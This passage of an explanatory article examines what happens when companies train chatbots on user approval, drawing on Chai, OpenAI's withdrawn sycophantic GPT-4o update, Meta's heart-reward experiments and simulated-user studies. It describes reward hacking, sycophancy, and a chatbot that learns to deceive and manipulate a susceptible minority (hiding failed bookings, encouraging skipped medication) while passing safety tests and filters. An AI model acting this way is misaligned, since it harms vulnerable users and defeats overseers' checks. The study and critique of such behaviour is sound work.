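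A standard test would not reveal this, because a model can score well largely by identifying the kind of chat. Han and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.85 for P[Love], which means that given one message with a heart and one without, the model scores the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. In the invented log, a model that used only the topic would score 0.70, while guessing would score 0.50.

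Nie and colleagues found this shortcut in Meta's character data. The ratio of positive to negative labels varied greatly between types of chat, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the reward models could predict labels from the type of chat instead of the quality of the reply.

P[Love] had learned more than topics, however. Han and colleagues had ten versions of their chat model answer the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each version's average P[Love] score with the change in how often real users gave heart reactions when they tried that version. The correlation was 0.95. Differences in topic cannot explain this, since the prompts were the same, so the reward model must have learned something about the replies themselves, which the researchers describe as mainly a positive tone.

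The researchers also worried that a reward model would learn less from labels on unrelated conversations than from direct comparisons between two replies, because it is unclear whether the user is reacting to the latest reply, an earlier one or their own message. They tested this by taking a public dataset of paired replies, keeping one reply from each pair at random, and labelling it 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 if they hadn't. Accuracy fell by only about 3% compared with training on pairs. But choosing at random gave every prompt an equal chance of a good or bad label, so the topic did not predict the label, and the experiment could not show what happens when it does.

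The shortcut does no harm when a company ranks replies to the same message, since they share a topic, but it matters when the company compares scores from different conversations. Suppose the company in the example keeps any exchange with a predicted chance of a heart above 10%. An ordinary companionship reply, at 25%, passes easily, but an answer about a recipe has to be twice as likely as usual to get a heart just to reach the threshold.

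### Choosing conversations by score

Companies can also skew the data when they choose which prompts to train on. Engineers want prompts that their model handles badly, so they often pick the ones with the lowest average reward scores. When Nie and colleagues tried this, role-play and romantic prompts became four times as common as they should have been. These prompts were not necessarily the hardest, because longer conversations received systematically lower scores and romantic role-play tends to run long.

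The cause is that preference training uses only the difference between two replies' scores for the same prompt. As Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, explain, any amount that depends only on the prompt can be added to all of its scores without changing a single comparison:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

Here *x* is the conversation, *y* is the reply, *r* is the original score and *c* is the added amount. Suppose two replies to a romantic message score 1 and 3, and two answers to a recipe question score 4 and 6. Both gaps are two points, so in each case the reward model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring reply 88% of the time. But the romantic replies average 2 and the recipe answers average 5. An engineer who selects the conversations with the lowest averages will select the romantic one, even though training didn't require scores to be comparable between conversations.

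Meta switched to choosing prompts whose replies varied most in score, a measure that does not change when every reply to a prompt gains the same amount. But some of the difference in average score between prompts reflects real differences in quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six reward models to select the best 30% of replies from a collection of general assistant prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average score first, estimated from a separate set of replies, lowered the human ratings of the selected replies for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Their data did not cover romantic role-play, so it is unknown whether the same is true there.

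In Meta's data, companionship chats were over-represented among the replies users hearted, because users liked them. Romantic chats were over-represented among replies with low reward scores, because the reward model seemed to rate them poorly. Engineers could therefore end up with extra romantic chats whether they selected hearted replies to find successes or low-scoring replies to find failures.

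Keeping only exchanges with clear feedback also favours long conversations. In WildChat, 82% of follow-ups expressed no clear opinion, and Peng and colleagues set aside most of these. The follow-ups that remain come disproportionately from people well into a conversation. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' messages in later turns contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

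### Habits from earlier turns

A stored conversation includes everything the model said before the reply being evaluated, and language models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given. If earlier versions of Tobias used a lot of emojis, those emojis are in the history each time the new model generates a reply during training, and it may add some of its own even if nothing rewards it for doing so.

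Nie and colleagues tested this by removing all emojis from the reward model's input, so that it could not reward them directly, while leaving the chat model's conversation histories unchanged. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. They concluded that a model can inherit a habit from conversation history and amplify it, and they began cleaning the histories as well.

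Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out another. A sentence that ends in three heart emojis usually has gushing words too, and hiding the emojis leaves those words in place. If the reward model scored that gushing tone highly, training could have encouraged the tone and increased emoji use with it. A second run with emojis removed from the histories would help distinguish the two explanations, but Nie and colleagues do not report one.

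The researchers did see something similar with stock phrases. At one point, 4.14% of replies contained "OMG" and 3.2% contained "mind blown", and they found that the model tended to repeat such phrases when they appeared in its prompts. Cleaning up the training examples and the prompts reduced repetitive phrases by 60% in live traffic.

Emojis and phrases are easy to count and delete, but a character's possessiveness is harder to remove from a chat history because it runs through whole conversations and the user's messages respond to it. If Meta stored the wedding conversation and trained a new model on a later turn, the model would learn to play Tobias in a chat where he had already told the user to forget the family and stay with him. The conversation would also be more likely to reach that turn if the user had liked hearing this.

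## What happened when companies trained on user reactions?

Chai and OpenAI have each published an account of letting users' reactions shape a chatbot's replies, and Meta has published two. In all four cases, users responded much as the company had hoped, at least at first, by staying longer, coming back more often or giving more approval. It is harder to tell whether the replies were good for users, because the companies measured engagement in far more detail than harm.

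### Chai shows users the most engaging reply

Chai left its chat model unchanged and used a reward model, a much smaller language model, to pick the best of four replies to each message. For the chat model, Irvine and colleagues used GPT-J 6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. It had been fine-tuned on novels and other literature because ordinary conversation data had made its replies bland.

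The researchers trained reward models on whether users kept chatting, whether they regenerated replies, and the star ratings they gave. They then compared the same chat model with and without a reward model in A/B tests, most of which lasted about twelve hours. With 12 million training examples, the reward model trained on continued chatting made conversations 51% longer, and the one trained on regeneration made them 21% longer.

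Star ratings helped least. Users had given four stars, the top rating, to 84% of the replies they rated, so it did little to distinguish one reply from another. A reward model used to identify four-star replies lengthened conversations by only 1%, which could be chance. One used to identify replies worth at least three stars lengthened them by about 10%, so avoiding bad replies apparently mattered more than finding excellent ones.

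Each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, whereas making the reward model ten times larger added only 5. A company that wants longer conversations therefore has a strong reason to keep every log.

Irvine and colleagues also ran a 30-day test on new users, with at least 10,000 people in each group. The table shows the change compared with using no reward model.

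| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Rate of regenerated replies | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most brought back the fewest users. The one trained to predict regenerations barely lengthened conversations but raised retention twice as much. The margins of error on retention are about ±4.5 points, so this difference is probably real, though the gap between 24.7% and 30.3% may not be. Longer conversations therefore don't necessarily mean more satisfied customers, even by Chai's own commercial standard.

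This also complicates the paper's headline result. The abstract reports conversations up to 70% longer and attributes a retention gain of more than 30% to that increase. But the group with the 30% gain had conversations only 16.8% longer, and the largest increase in conversation length among the tests described is 54%. Part of that 54% came from switching to a differently fine-tuned chat model, which lengthened conversations by 16% without any reward model. The paper also has "X" in place of several numbers, so it is best read as a draft. The gains are also relative, so if 10 in 100 new users would normally be active on day 30, a 30% gain means 13 would be. Irvine and colleagues do not give the underlying rates.

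The researchers left out conversations of more than 100 messages when they measured average length, because a few very long ones make the average unstable. On one day in October 2022, 1.2% of conversations had more than 500 messages and 0.1% had more than 5,000. The exclusion is statistically reasonable, but it removes the conversations in which an unhealthy attachment would be easiest to see. The paper also doesn't measure users' well-being or whether the winning replies were more flattering, sexual or possessive than the losing ones.

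This method can only change what users see so much, because the reward model chooses among replies the chat model already writes. Suppose 5% of Tobias's candidate replies beg the user to stay, and the reward model always scores them highest. With four candidates, the chance that at least one begs is 1 − 0.95⁴, so users would see begging in about 19% of replies. With sixteen candidates, they would see it in 56%. Chai tested sixteen and found that conversations grew by another 14%, but it stayed with four because of the computing cost and the delay. Each extra second of waiting shortened conversations by about 3%. Chai would not have been limited to the chat model's existing replies if it had trained that model on the same scores.

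### OpenAI withdraws an update

OpenAI trained the chat model itself on user reactions. ChatGPT is a general assistant, but many people use it for personal advice and company. In April 2025, an update made it much more sycophantic. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Monday OpenAI was withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version of its GPT-4o model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

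OpenAI's update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

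A company can reward flattery without intending to. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply three points higher. If the thumbs reward counts for a fifth as much as the main reward, the honest reply scores 0.4 points higher overall. If it counts for half as much, the flattering reply scores 0.5 points higher. OpenAI has not said what weights it used.

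*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how the update passed its tests. Engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the replies from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

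The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH, a planned update, was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users too much. But OpenAI did not require new versions to pass a sycophancy test before release, HH did well on other evaluations, and users who tried it liked it. OpenAI says it released HH because of those users' reactions, and that this was the wrong call.

Users' preferences had influenced HH twice, first through the thumbs reward and then through the choice among finished versions. An A/B test used to choose which model to release works a little like training, because it selects for whatever users respond to. Removing thumbs data from the reward would not have removed the influence of the A/B test.

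Users began complaining as soon as the update reached everyone. One of them jokingly proposed opening a cafe that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery and began a full rollback the next day.

Neither account explains why people in the A/B test liked a model that so many others found absurd. People may prefer a flattering reply in a single comparison but tire of flattery after many replies. The people who complained in public were also a self-selected group, so the average user may have preferred HH. If so, the test measured preferences correctly, and the mistake was treating them as proof that the model was good for people.

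OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the rollback, says the model became sycophantic because the company focused too much on short-term feedback, and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might help, but daily return is already a longer-term signal than a thumbs-up, and HH did well on both.

OpenAI rolled ChatGPT back to GG, a late-March version that had already been trained on users' preferences. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was also sycophantic, but OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

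*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of a Wall Street Journal story, describes a method that OpenAI called "local user preference optimization". Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two replies and recorded which they preferred, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the results. Early versions trained heavily on this data improved little on OpenAI's science and reasoning tests but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers. Some employees warned that relying too much on such signals could make the model unsafe.

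This history makes it hard to say how much the thumbs reward contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's staff concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. In its public account, the company more cautiously blamed a combination of changes. These conclusions deserve to be taken seriously because they come from people with full access to the training. But neither account describes a version of the update trained without the thumbs reward, and OpenAI published no measurements of how sycophantic HH was.

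It is also hard to tell what caused the harm to users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified almost 50 cases in which someone had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital, and three died. HH was available to everyone for only a few days, so it cannot explain crises that developed over weeks or months, although earlier sycophantic versions might have contributed. OpenAI and some experts think it is still unclear how far chatbots cause such crises and how far they affect people who would have become ill anyway.

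OpenAI continued to use user signals. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that chief executive Sam Altman told employees in December 2025 to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". A person who had worked on GPT-4o said such signals had given daily use a "wow" bump. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it had changed its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence and that it balanced this feedback with expert review.

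In the meantime, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6%, according to VentureBeat. Many users found the new model cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, some of whom thought of the older model as a friend. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention.

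### Meta rewards hearts

Meta's experiment with heart reactions comes closest to isolating the effect of training on approval. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to P[Love], a reward model that predicts hearts. The weights were 0.7 for helpfulness, as judged by paid annotators, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts. Meta then randomly assigned users of its Meta AI assistant to one of the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

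| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals in testing | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means about 1,280 per million replies instead of 1,000. For the smaller weight, the gain was 97 hearts per million, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 187. That interval is probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent even though they had assigned users, not prompts, to the test groups, and one user can give many hearts. The smaller gain could therefore be due to chance, but the larger one is much less likely to be.

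Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little, because adding the same amount to every reward score would change them without changing which replies the reward model prefers. The differences in points are easier to interpret, and they show a loss that is real but smaller than "16%" suggests. By the standard preference formula, a gap of 0.25 points means that the helpfulness model would favour the original version over the one with the larger heart weight about 56% of the time. For the smaller weight, the figure is about 52%.

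The most visible effect of training a general assistant on hearts was a change in tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, though their average length stayed within 2% of the original. Among the ten most common uses of the assistant, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, the kinds of conversation where they had already been most common.

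However, the models may have earned more hearts without giving better relationship support. A user quarrelling with a sister might give a reply a heart because it is kinder or because it takes the user's side, and Han and colleagues did not measure whether the models agreed with users more.

The model also learned to say goodbye, because farewells had attracted hearts in the training data and adding them easily raised the P[Love] score. This is reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a score is measured to raise it without doing what it was meant to measure. In one example, a user greeted the assistant, which replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times, and the model with the larger heart weight said goodbye after nearly every message. Han and colleagues saw such obvious cases only in that model, but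 the use of "bye" nearly tripled even with the smaller weight. Both heart-trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

Hearts and continued chatting can thus push a model in opposite directions, and neither score depends on whether the user should go to the wedding. If a company trained Tobias on hearts, he might learn to send the user off with a loving good night, while training him on whether the user writes again would probably favor "Stay here with me tonight."

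The safety results are inconclusive. Violations rose by about 1.4 percentage points with the smaller heart weight but no further with the larger one, and we can't tell whether the change is noise without knowing how many prompts the test contained. Han and colleagues did find that safety and heart scores tended to conflict, while helpfulness and heart scores tended to rise together. They do not report whether people in the experiment chatted longer or returned more often.

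### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Meta's work on its companion characters covers many more rounds of training but is less informative about the effect of user reactions alone. Nie and colleagues built fifteen versions of the model, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. Annotators' preferences remained the main reward throughout. To help choose replies for training, the team ended up using only two predictions of user behaviour: whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would send another message.

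Seven of the eight models released after launch increased engagement over the model they replaced. Engagement breadth reflects how often people used the characters during the test week, and depth reflects how much the active users did. Version 14 had the largest gain in breadth, 8.8%, and raised depth by 11.2%. The largest gain in depth was 19.4%. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%.

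Some of these gains came from new features. Letting characters draw pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7% in version 9. Version 10, which let characters send pictures unprompted and included other improvements, raised it by another 2.1%. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the growth over the whole period did not come entirely from model updates. Each test lasted only a week, which is too short to show whether people tired of a new version.

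Training on recent conversations increased engagement more than training on older ones. In one A/B test, Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and the other on prompts from earlier versions. The model trained on the newer prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. According to them, training works best on situations that come up in the current model's conversations. This means old logs become less useful, and companies should train each new model on its immediate predecessor's conversations.

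Version 12 was the exception to the steady gains. Breadth rose only 0.05%, and depth fell by 2.9%. The problem had been visible in the reward models' scores. A reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, while the figure for successful versions was usually between 50% and 65%. A second reward model, trained on conversations with Meta's testers and annotators, scored version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time. Version 12 had overfitted to the first reward model, meaning it had learned to earn high scores from that reward model without becoming more engaging to people. The chatbot's use of emojis had also jumped in versions 11 and 12.

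Meta then adopted a rule that a new version should win no more than 65% of a reward model's comparisons, and ideally about 60%. Engineers treat large differences between the two reward models' results as a warning. Partly because of version 12, Meta also decided against using predicted user reactions as a direct target in reinforcement learning. Engagement rose again in versions 13 to 15.

These precautions protect against a reward model that mispredicts what users like, but they would not help when the predictions are accurate and users like something that is bad for them. Version 12 failed Meta's A/B test because people used it less, while HH passed OpenAI's because people used it more. If version 12 had flattered users in a way they enjoyed, it would have counted as a success on Meta's engagement measures.

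### Better service or more compliance?

Nie and colleagues also tracked how the characters' replies changed from the first version to the fifteenth. On prompts from real users, false refusals fell from over 20% to under 5%. Preachy replies fell from about 25% to under 18%, and replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. The share of replies that Meta's automatic judge rated as cooperative rose from under 60% to over 80%.

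Meta sees the result as a better product rather than a more compliant one, because the characters stay in role and answer harmless questions. Someone who creates a rude pirate, for example, doesn't want him to apologise for his language or refuse to discuss rum. Some of the improvement also corrected an earlier mistake. False refusals on internal test prompts had risen above 30% in versions 5 and 6, which Nie and colleagues attribute to overcautious safety training.

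The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 7.5% in version 7, before the public launch. This part of the change came mainly from paid annotators, who had been marking violations and rewriting the replies, rather than from user reactions.

But the same figures would also fit a model that had become more willing to say yes to everything. Suppose users make 1,000 requests, of which 900 are harmless and 100 deserve a refusal or an objection. An early version wrongly refuses 180 of the harmless requests and rightly refuses 90 of the others. A later version wrongly refuses only 45. If it still refuses 90 of the bad requests, it has improved, but if it refuses only 50, it has reduced false refusals while also complying with more requests that it shouldn't. The false refusal rate is 5% in both cases, and the cooperation score might be higher in the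 second.

One kind of error can rise as the other falls. In the WildChat experiment by Peng and colleagues, the reward model that accepted nearly all answers to harmless requests usually failed to recognise when a refusal was right. In Meta's heart experiment, false refusals fell by 1.1 percentage points with the smaller heart weight, and safety violations rose by 1.4. Those changes are too small to prove much. Han and colleagues published both figures, but Nie and colleagues give false refusals for each version of the characters without a corresponding rate of safety violations.

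Meta required each version to pass automatic safety tests and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, and the live product blocked prompts and replies that broke its rules. These checks make a large rise in plainly dangerous replies unlikely. But a version could pass and still score worse than the one before it, and the safety rules may not cover a character that encourages a family quarrel.

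The other measures that Nie and colleagues list would not detect this either. They cover length, formatting, emojis, stock phrases, tone, cooperation, preachiness and obedience to instructions. None measures whether a character agrees with a false belief, pressures someone to stay, brings up sex unprompted or leaves the user more dependent on it. The list has no sycophancy test, though the last version dates from April 2025, the same month OpenAI found that it needed one.

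Tobias's answer about the wedding would do well on the measures Meta did use. "I do get it. Forget them. Stay here with me tonight" is short, warm and cooperative, and it doesn't lecture or refuse. If he had urged the user to call the sister and reconsider, an automatic judge might have rated the answer preachy. If the user had set him up as a devoted boyfriend who always takes their side, the same advice could also have counted as violating his instructions.

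## Does training on approval make models more compliant, and with whom?

None of the companies' accounts measured how often a model agreed with users when it should have objected. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested this by repeatedly training a chatbot on its users' approval. Language models played the users, so the experiment shows how training on a given kind of feedback changes a chatbot, but not how many people give such feedback.

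### Training on simulated approval

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained for safety. In most scenarios, a second copy of the model simulated the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, enough to train the chatbot without repeating any.

After each batch of conversations, the researchers kept the highest-rated sixteenth as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones (ten of each from 160 conversations), to imitate thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies like the good examples more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely. Unlike DPO, KTO doesn't need two replies to the same message, so it suits a product that shows users only one. The updated chatbot held the next batch of conversations,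 and the cycle continued until ratings stopped rising.

| Scenario | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful habit or impulse, such as drug use or theft | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip or a table | Not mentioning that the booking system had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky step | The user taking the step and enjoying it | To play down the risks |
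| Political questions | Agreement with the user's apparent views | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The chatbot behaved well at the start, except for some lapses when it gave advice on risky steps. Harmful replies became common within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. In one conversation, a simulated organ transplant patient asked whether it was safe to skip a dose of their anti-rejection drug. The trained chatbot suggested taking a little break. The patient skipped the dose and reported feeling free, and the chatbot congratulated them. This goes beyond sycophancy because the patient had been undecided. The chatbot influenced what the patient did, and the patient's good mood then raised its ratings.

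Some of this behaviour spread to situations outside the training. When the chatbot was trained only on therapy-style talk, its average rating on political questions rose from 6.8 to 9.6, as high as when a chatbot was trained on political questions. Training on bookings had no such effect. A company that trains a general assistant on companion chats therefore can't assume that any new compliance will be limited to those chats.

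### A gameable minority

In these first runs, every user rewarded bad replies. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy-style conversations, since many people with a harmful habit want help to stop. So they divided the users into a "gameable" group, who rewarded encouragement of the habit, and everyone else, who rewarded honest help. The chatbot could see a short profile of each user, much like the information a commercial chatbot's memory feature provides. The profiles implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

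Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to treat the others properly. The researchers showed this with two nearly identical profiles of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had shouted at his sous chef and his wife. The chatbot suggested exploring the causes of his anger when the profile described him as open to feedback, but told him to shout more when the profile described him as gullible.

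The average ratings show why a company might not notice.

| Training | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| All users gameable | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| 2% of users gameable | 6.5 | 7.1 |

A chatbot trained only on gameable users got very low ratings from everyone else. In a mixed population, such ratings discourage the chatbot from treating everyone the way it treats gameable users, but they don't protect the gameable users themselves. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users got higher ratings from both groups than the original chatbot did.

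In follow-up tests, half the users were gameable, and the chatbot learned to tell them from the others without any mention of gullibility. In one test, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to use this difference faster than it had learned to use gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made a safety-trained model more careful. In the hardest versions, the opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, so the chatbot had to rely on the user's next reply. In those versions, it gave harmful answers in about 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users, who had never rewarded such answers.

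### Why the average can look safe

Suppose Tobias has 10,000 conversations with users who are thinking of skipping a family wedding, 200 of them with users who are easily swayed. He can reply carefully by asking what the sister said, or take the user's side and say "Forget them." The careful reply gets a heart 2% of the time from both groups. Taking the user's side gets a heart from 20% of the easily swayed users but only 1% of the others.

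| What Tobias does | Hearts from 9,800 other conversations | Hearts from 200 easily swayed users | Total | Conversations in which he takes the user's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies carefully to everyone | 196 | 4 | 200 | 0% |
| Takes everyone's side | 98 | 40 | 138 | 100% |
| Takes only the easily swayed users' side | 196 | 40 | 236 | 2% |

A company that compared the first two rows would correctly conclude that its users preferred careful replies on average. But the behaviour in the third row earns the most hearts, so training on hearts pushes Tobias towards it if anything in the conversation distinguishes the two groups. He then behaves well in 98% of conversations. Someone who reads 100 at random would find two bad ones on average, and would have a 13% chance of finding none. Yet among the replies with hearts, which the company will learn from next, 17% take the user's side.

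The cue can be quite unreliable. Taking the user's side raises the chance of a heart by 18 percentage points with an easily swayed user and lowers it by one point with anyone else, so it earns more hearts on average whenever the chance that the user is easily swayed exceeds 1 in 19, or about 5%. If the phrase "You're the only one who gets it" raised that chance from 2% to 6%, Tobias would earn the most hearts by siding with everyone who wrote it, even though 94% of them would have been more likely to give the careful reply a heart.

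Tobias may not need a cue if easily swayed people also use the app more. If they make up 2% of users but each has five times as many conversations as other users, they account for about 9% of the logged conversations. This is above the 5% threshold, so taking everyone's side gets more hearts than replying carefully, even though 98% of users still favour the careful reply.

Ordinary tests may miss the problem too. Williams and colleagues gave their models two public sycophancy tests, which include users who suggest a wrong answer to a quiz question or say they like the poem they want feedback on. On the quiz test, where a higher score is worse, the original chatbot scored 0.14 and the version trained with 2% gameable users scored 0.13. The toxicity score also fell slightly after training, from 0.12 to 0.10. These tests don't include anyone like the gullible Mateo. The researchers recommend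 inspecting replies to the kinds of conversations used in training, but usually only the company has access to those conversations.

### Safety data and filters

In one of two attempted remedies, Williams and colleagues added public examples of safe behaviour to every round of training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the test scores, so a company relying on such tests would have thought the remedy had worked. In therapy-style talk, the quiz score fell to 0.06 and the toxicity score to 0.04, but the chatbot still encouraged users' harmful behaviour.

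The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. One of several versions scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed every conversation that scored above 2. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every case, and none solved the problem.

Filtering failed for different reasons in different scenarios. In therapy-style talk and politics, the judge recognised most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned from borderline ones that got through. A reply that gently excuses smoking may be acceptable, but if such replies consistently get better ratings than ones that don't, training keeps making the chatbot more inclined to excuse it. The chatbot can end up giving worse replies than any in the filtered data.

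In the booking scenario, the judge removed false confirmations, so the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. When the booking system failed, the chatbot didn't mention the failure, agreed that subtitles could be tiring, and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first. The judge often let such replies through, even though it had been told that the user couldn't see the error and that hiding one was deceptive. A filter on Tobias might likewise delete "Forget them" and leave "Are you sure she really wants you there?"

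Reading the chatbot's reasoning is not a dependable safeguard either. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning mostly justified the harmful reply and almost never led the model to avoid it.

### How much a simulation can show

The main limitation is that the researchers assumed gameable users exist and decided what they would reward. The experiment shows that a training method can find and exploit such people if they exist. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the scenarios are also artificial. The booking system always failed, and risky steps consistently led to a good experience. Conversations had only one or two rounds of training feedback. In exploratory runs with up to ten, training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm.

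Real users also give feedback on far fewer replies than the simulated users did, and companies usually combine several rewards. But the researchers got similar results with three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and they expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. The experiment is good evidence that this can happen, but it doesn't show how often it does in a real app.

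### Do people reward agreement?

Experiments with people can test part of the assumption. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. On 7-point scales, people who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated its replies 0.46 points higher than the other group did, and their likelihood of using it again 0.61 points higher. They were also 1.03 points more convinced that they had been in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. Results were similar when another 1,605 people read replies to written dilemmas.

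The replies that people rated highest also left them less willing to apologise, and a reward model trained on the ratings would learn to prefer those replies. However, the preference was moderate and was measured with questionnaires rather than hearts or actual return visits. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. The other chatbot disapproved of what people had done, so participants may have disliked the criticism more than they enjoyed the endorsement.

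In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabelled chatbots, which affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. The affirming chatbot was the one that 54.6% most wanted to continue with, while a large minority preferred one of the other two. Those who chose the affirming chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

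In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal problems with a chatbot in 12 sessions, Ibrahim and colleagues found little sign that people tire of flattery. People's sense that the chatbot understood them grew faster with an affirming chatbot than with a neutral one. By the end, those with the affirming chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with a neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). The trial was short compared with the year or more that many people spend on a companion app.

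Neither study found an easily recognisable group of susceptible people. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, no personal trait significantly changed how much people preferred endorsement. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. These results suggest that gullible people aren't the only ones who reward sycophancy. If a preference for agreement is widespread, training on approval can make a model more compliant with almost everyone, even without targeting particular users. Both studies dealt mainly with everyday conflicts and decisions among American adults, so they provide little evidence about people in a crisis.

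### Warmth and accuracy

Approval can also make a model more compliant indirectly, through its tone. Meta's heart-trained models became more cheerful, and training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing the facts. They used supervised fine-tuning to train five models on the rewritten replies, and compared each model with its original version on medical questions, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

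In the paper's main analysis, the warm models' error rate was higher by an average of 7.4 percentage points. (The abstract gives a higher range, 10 to 30 points.) The gap widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. A warm model could therefore give a worse answer to the same medical question if the person asking sounded unhappy, and unhappiness is common among people who use chatbots for companionship.

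To check whether any fine-tuning would have the same effect, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so warmth was probably the cause. The warm models still refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and all but one small model did equally well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A company's usual checks could therefore miss the problem, as with the gameable minority.

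This experiment did not use hearts or any other approval signal. Together with Meta's results, it suggests that training on approval makes models warmer and that warmer models agree more with users' false claims, but no one has tracked both steps in a single model. It's also possible to be warm and honest. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of kind disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but they did not test this.

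### When agreement is the right answer

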